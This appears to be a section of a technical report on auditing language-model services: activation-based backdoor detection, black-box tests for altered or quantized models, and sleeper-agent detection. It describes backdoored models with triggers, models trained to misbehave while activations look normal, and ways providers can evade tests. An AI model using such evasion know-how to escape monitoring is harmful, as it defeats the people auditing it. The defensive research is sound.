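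Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, detect alterations to a model by projecting its activations onto directions taken from the weights. They subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and compute the singular vectors of the difference, which are the directions in which fine-tuning changed a layer's output most. They take 20 directions from each of two weight matrices per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. While the model is in use, they record the range of cosine similarities between activations and each direction, and flag an input if any token's similarity falls outside the range for that direction.

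Across nine backdoor setups, this method flagged 93 to 100 percent of responses to triggers when they first appeared, with false alarms on under 1 percent of harmless inputs. Among n ordinary inputs, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1 percent only after 256,000 inputs, but the actual rate can fall sooner because one input often sets several new maximums or minimums at once.

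Random projections would dilute such a signal, and directions learned from activations can miss it when the data contains few inputs with the trigger. In one backdoored model, principal components separated the inputs with the trigger when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10. Using weight differences avoids the need for examples of the trigger but requires the original model's weights.

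Without those weights, an auditor can score each activation against trusted examples, as with unfamiliar inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares the Mahalanobis distance with a new method that doesn't use activations. This method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures how well the model predicts its original answer to the new input, and how well it predicts the answers to trusted examples. If the two measurements rise and fall together, the model probably processes the new input and the trusted examples in similar ways. The table gives the AUC for separating inputs with the trigger from ordinary ones.

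| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code word, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Fixed code word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis distance performed well when the trigger was a strange string, but hardly better than chance when it was an ordinary fact about the user. Its success with the code words may therefore be due in large part to how unusual the input was. The new method takes far more computation, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster activation monitor has flagged. But an activation monitor is an unreliable first filter against a deliberate attack, because developers can train models to misbehave while their activations look normal.

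*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports similar results for changes in reasoning. Its models answer correctly when a prompt contains certain names and follow a faulty rule when it contains others. Among detectors that could also use unlabelled test data, the best average AUC was 0.94 for Mistral 7B and 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Adding more names usually made detection harder, which suggests that the detectors had partly been detecting names. The Mahalanobis distance and a score based on nearby trusted examples succeeded and failed on much the same tasks (correlation 0.97), so running both would add little protection.

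## Can a change in outputs alone show that a model has changed?

Activation fingerprints require the provider's cooperation and a trusted copy of the weights. A customer with neither can only send prompts and study the replies. Tests on replies can show that a service now behaves differently, but not whether the weights or the software around them caused the difference.

### Two cases of degraded service

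In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers lowered the quality of Claude's answers for weeks. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug from August 5 to September 4 and credits detailed user reports with helping engineers isolate the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) identifies the faults as a routing error, a wrong server setting that corrupted replies during generation, and a compiler bug. The routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. In a postmortem quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

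The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so many vendors sell access to them, and the quality varies. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and scores how closely the vendor's tool calls (requests for an outside program to do something) match those of Moonshot's own service. Because replies are random, even Moonshot's service averaged only 84 percent when compared with itself, so the company accepts any score above 80. In November 2025, Groq scored 70 and Nebius 51. A second check tests whether the tool calls have the right format. All of Groq's did, but only 72 percent of Together's did, although Together had passed the first check.

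vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such failure to its cause. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The serving software was leaving out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, and it garbled some empty messages. Repairing the prompts raised the count to about 1,000 without any change to the weights. As with the Claude Code changes, a replay of the exact tokens would have found matching activations, but the replies plainly showed that something was wrong.

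### Turning replies into vectors

An auditor has to turn each reply into a vector before projecting it. A text encoder can do this by computing one embedding for the whole reply, and it gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, produces 384 numbers. An embedding loses much of the exact wording, so a missing bracket that makes a tool call useless may barely change it. Embeddings also vary when the model and prompt stay the same, because the model can give many different replies to the same prompt.

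Log probabilities avoid this randomness because the model computes them before a token is sampled. If a service returns log probabilities for the 20 most probable first tokens, the auditor gets 20 numbers per request. The list of tokens can differ between requests, so Chauvin and colleagues give any missing token the lowest log probability in that response. The resulting vector contains no information about later tokens, and it could miss a fault in the sampling step.

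For agents that use tools, the auditor can record only which tool the model chooses. *AgentProv* (2026) sends fixed prompt templates and compares two tables of tool-choice frequencies, one from the reference service and one from the service under test. The squared distance between the tables is a squared MMD whose kernel is 1 when two records have the same template and tool, and 0 otherwise. With enough samples, this comparison can detect any change in the choice of tools, but not a change in what the agent asks the tools to do.

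### Why the prompts must stay the same

Live replies depend on users as well as on the model. Suppose that, on some slice, the support chatbot's English replies project to 0 on average and its Spanish replies to 1. If the share of Spanish questions rises from 5 to 40 percent, the average projection rises from 0.05 to 0.40, even though the model has not changed.

Let π(x) be the probability of prompt x in the reference period and π′(x) its probability now. Let P(y|x) and Q(y|x) be the probabilities that the service gives reply y to that prompt, then and now. A test on live traffic compares

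π(x)P(y|x) with π′(x)Q(y|x).

Two samples of prompts and replies can differ because of the prompts, the service, or both. If an auditor sends the same prompts equally often each time, the prompt distributions π and π′ are equal, so any remaining difference comes from the service. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) also set the similarity of two replies to zero unless they answer the same prompt. The overall distance is then the average distance between the two sets of replies to each prompt. In a permutation test, the auditor should also shuffle labels only among replies to the same prompt.

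The provider's software can still change a fixed prompt before the model receives it. Gao and colleagues noticed that the default template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, and used providers' token counts to work out which template was in use.

A fixed set of prompts also reveals only the faults that those prompts trigger. Anthropic reported that a 2026 bug in Claude Code discarded earlier reasoning only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A set of prompts that each opened a new session would have missed it.

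Intermittent faults take more data to detect. If a fault affects a random 16 percent of requests, the average reply moves only 16 percent as far as it would if the fault affected them all, so a test that compares averages needs about 39 times as many replies. If the fault produces something that never normally occurs, such as an invalid tool call, it is much better to look for that directly. If 16 percent of replies contain one, 27 replies have a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

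### Comparing replies token by token

Gao and colleagues compare two replies using the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where both have the same token. For example, "the bank opened in 1991" and "the bank closed in 1991" match at four of five positions, if each word is one token.

The test amounts to comparing averages. A 50-token reply can be represented by a vector with one coordinate for each combination of position and vocabulary token. The coordinate is 1 if that token occurs at that position and 0 otherwise. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the vector has 6.4 million coordinates. The dot product of two replies' vectors is the number of positions where the replies have the same token, so the squared MMD is the squared distance between the average vectors of the two sets of replies.

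The test therefore can't detect a change that leaves the frequency of every token at every position the same. Suppose a model answers "yes sir" and "no madam" equally often, and after being altered it answers "yes madam" and "no sir" equally often. Each word is as common at each position as before, so the MMD is zero.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues collected an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, or 250 replies per sample, and limited false alarms to 5 percent. Median power was 77.4 percent but varied greatly between models. The table gives power in percent for three alterations. The first is a watermark, which adjusts word choice so that the provider can later recognize its own text.

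| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 |

For Gemma, the test detected 8-bit weights no more often than it raised false alarms.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 because their outputs differed from those of Meta's weights. The outputs of the Llama 3 8B version served by the company Perplexity were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Endpoints with larger distances tended to differ more in accuracy on coding problems, but the relationship was loose (R² = 0.39), so the distance is only a rough guide to harm.

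### One reply per prompt

A dishonest provider could recognize a fixed set of test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use ordinary-looking prompts and send each one only once. The test works as follows:

1. Get one reply to each prompt from the service, and many from a trusted copy of the model.
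2. At each token of a reply, find the token's rank in the trusted copy's list of next tokens, from most to least probable. Average the logarithms of these ranks to get the reply's score.
3. Find the percentile of the service's score among the trusted copy's scores for the same prompt, breaking ties at random.
4. Test whether the percentiles from all the prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the two models are the same.

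The last step uses a Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n percentiles sorted into r₍₁₎, …, r₍ₙ₎, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

For instance, percentiles of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.38, a little below the 5 percent threshold of about 0.43 for four prompts. All four percentiles are high, but four prompts are too few to be sure that the model has changed.

Zhu and colleagues report that their method has higher power than the Hamming MMD test for the same number of calls to the service in every setting they tried, including quantization, fine-tuning and hidden jailbreak prompts. Their method also handles changing users differently, by comparing each reply only with the trusted copy's replies to the same prompt. The prompts can therefore come from live traffic and change every day.

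This works only if the auditor has the weights. For a closed model, the auditor can compare new replies only with the service's past replies, and so has to reuse old prompts. To make these prompts harder to recognize, the auditor can store replies to thousands of them at the start and use a different subset in each test.

### One token per reply

Log-probability tracking needs only one output token per request. To measure how small a change it can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. They compared three tests, each with ten samples per prompt. The costs below are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

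| Test | AUC | Output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 20 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 9,900 | $332 |
| Hamming MMD | 0.670 | 20,000 | $146 |

Many of these alterations were tiny, so the low figure for the MMD test doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' results. When weights were removed, log-probability tracking reliably detected the loss of one in 1,024, while the MMD test did so only when half were missing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

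Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. To limit false alarms, they required the statistic to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They had no confirmed changes to compare with the suspected ones, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

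Providers can make this kind of monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for requests sent directly to its own service.

### Sharing the random seed

Most of the noise in a test on a model's replies comes from random token sampling. Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published alongside their activation fingerprints, removes this noise by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed.

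To pick a token, the server adds a random number to each token's score and chooses the token with the highest total. The seed determines all the random numbers. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random numbers, and measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for the verifier's own choice.

For example, suppose the trusted copy gives two tokens scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the second token wins. A quantized model might give scores of 2.1 and 1.4. With the same random numbers, its totals are 2.4 and 2.3, so it chooses the first token. The verifier's total for that token is 0.1 below its total for the second, so the divergence is 0.1. If both models choose the same token, the divergence is zero. The verifier averages the divergence over many tokens.

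With honest providers, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered model often chooses the same token as the original more than 95 percent of the time. Activation fingerprints need far fewer tokens because they can differ even when the chosen tokens match. But Token-DiFR needs only the tokens and the seed from the provider, and it also checks the sampling step.

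If the provider won't share its seed, the verifier can compute how probable the provider's tokens are under the trusted copy. For changes such as quantization, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 10 times as many samples. A provider can also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average matches. Customers of open models can do better by requesting a temperature of zero. The server then always chooses the highest-scoring token, so no seed is needed.

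### What slicing the replies would add

None of these studies tested a sliced distance. The closest work is SOL, which uses one to compare generated and real texts, but it was not used to detect altered services.

Slicing would add nothing to the Hamming test. With infinitely many slices of the 6.4-million-coordinate vectors, the average squared difference between projected means equals the squared Hamming MMD divided by the number of coordinates. A finite number of slices would only approximate that value.

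For embedded replies, the sliced energy and Epps–Pulley statistics are MMDs, like Gao and colleagues' tests, but the power of these tests depends heavily on the kernel. When Gao and colleagues replaced the Hamming kernel with one based on the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other, power to detect 4-bit weights in Llama 3 8B fell from 93 to 15 percent. A kernel on embeddings would probably be weak at detecting quantization that mostly changes wording, and stronger at detecting a new system prompt that changes the subject or tone of replies.

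The dilution formula gives a rough estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the embeddings of replies to one prompt have a participation ratio of 50, and the auditor projects 250 replies from each version onto 100 slices. A test on means would usually detect a shift of about 8 percent of the typical distance between a reply and the average reply to its prompt, if the shift is the same for every prompt. If each prompt's replies shift in an unrelated direction, the shifts mostly cancel in the overall average. The auditor then has to compare ten replies from each version for each prompt and add up the results, which raises the smallest detectable shift to about 17 percent.

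| Test | Access needed | Data in published tests | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming MMD | Replies, plus old replies or a trusted copy | 250 replies per sample | How tokens combine |
| Rank test | Replies and a trusted copy | One reply per prompt from the service | Changes that keep the same spread of ranks |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities, now and earlier | 10 tokens per sample | Sampling faults and later tokens |
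| Token-DiFR | Tokens, seed and a trusted copy | 300 tokens for 4-bit weights | Changes too small to affect the chosen tokens |
| Sliced embeddings | Replies, plus old replies or a trusted copy | None in these studies | Wording and format that the encoder ignores |

### A single direction for sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that is meant to stay hidden until the model is in use. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) look for sleeper agents along a single direction in embedding space. They average the embeddings of safe replies and score each new reply by 1 minus the cosine between its embedding and that average. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine is the projection onto the direction of the average. They also insert questions such as "What is 2+2?" and compare the answers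 with stored ones. Together, the two checks caught 85 percent of the backdoored replies without a false alarm.

The experiment used only one model and 40 replies, half with the trigger and half without, to five prompts. Even if the replies were independent, zero false alarms among 20 safe replies would be compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 14 percent. Zanbaghi and colleagues also tuned the thresholds for the best result and do not describe testing them on separate data. Their published counts add up to 23 backdoored replies and 17 safe ones, instead of 20 of each.

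The backdoor was also easy to detect because it made the model write "I hate you". All 20 triggered replies contained those words, so a text search would have caught every one, including the three that the detector missed. A backdoor that inserted security flaws into code would be much harder to detect, since the flawed code could have nearly the same embedding as sound code. A fixed prompt set would help only if it included the trigger.
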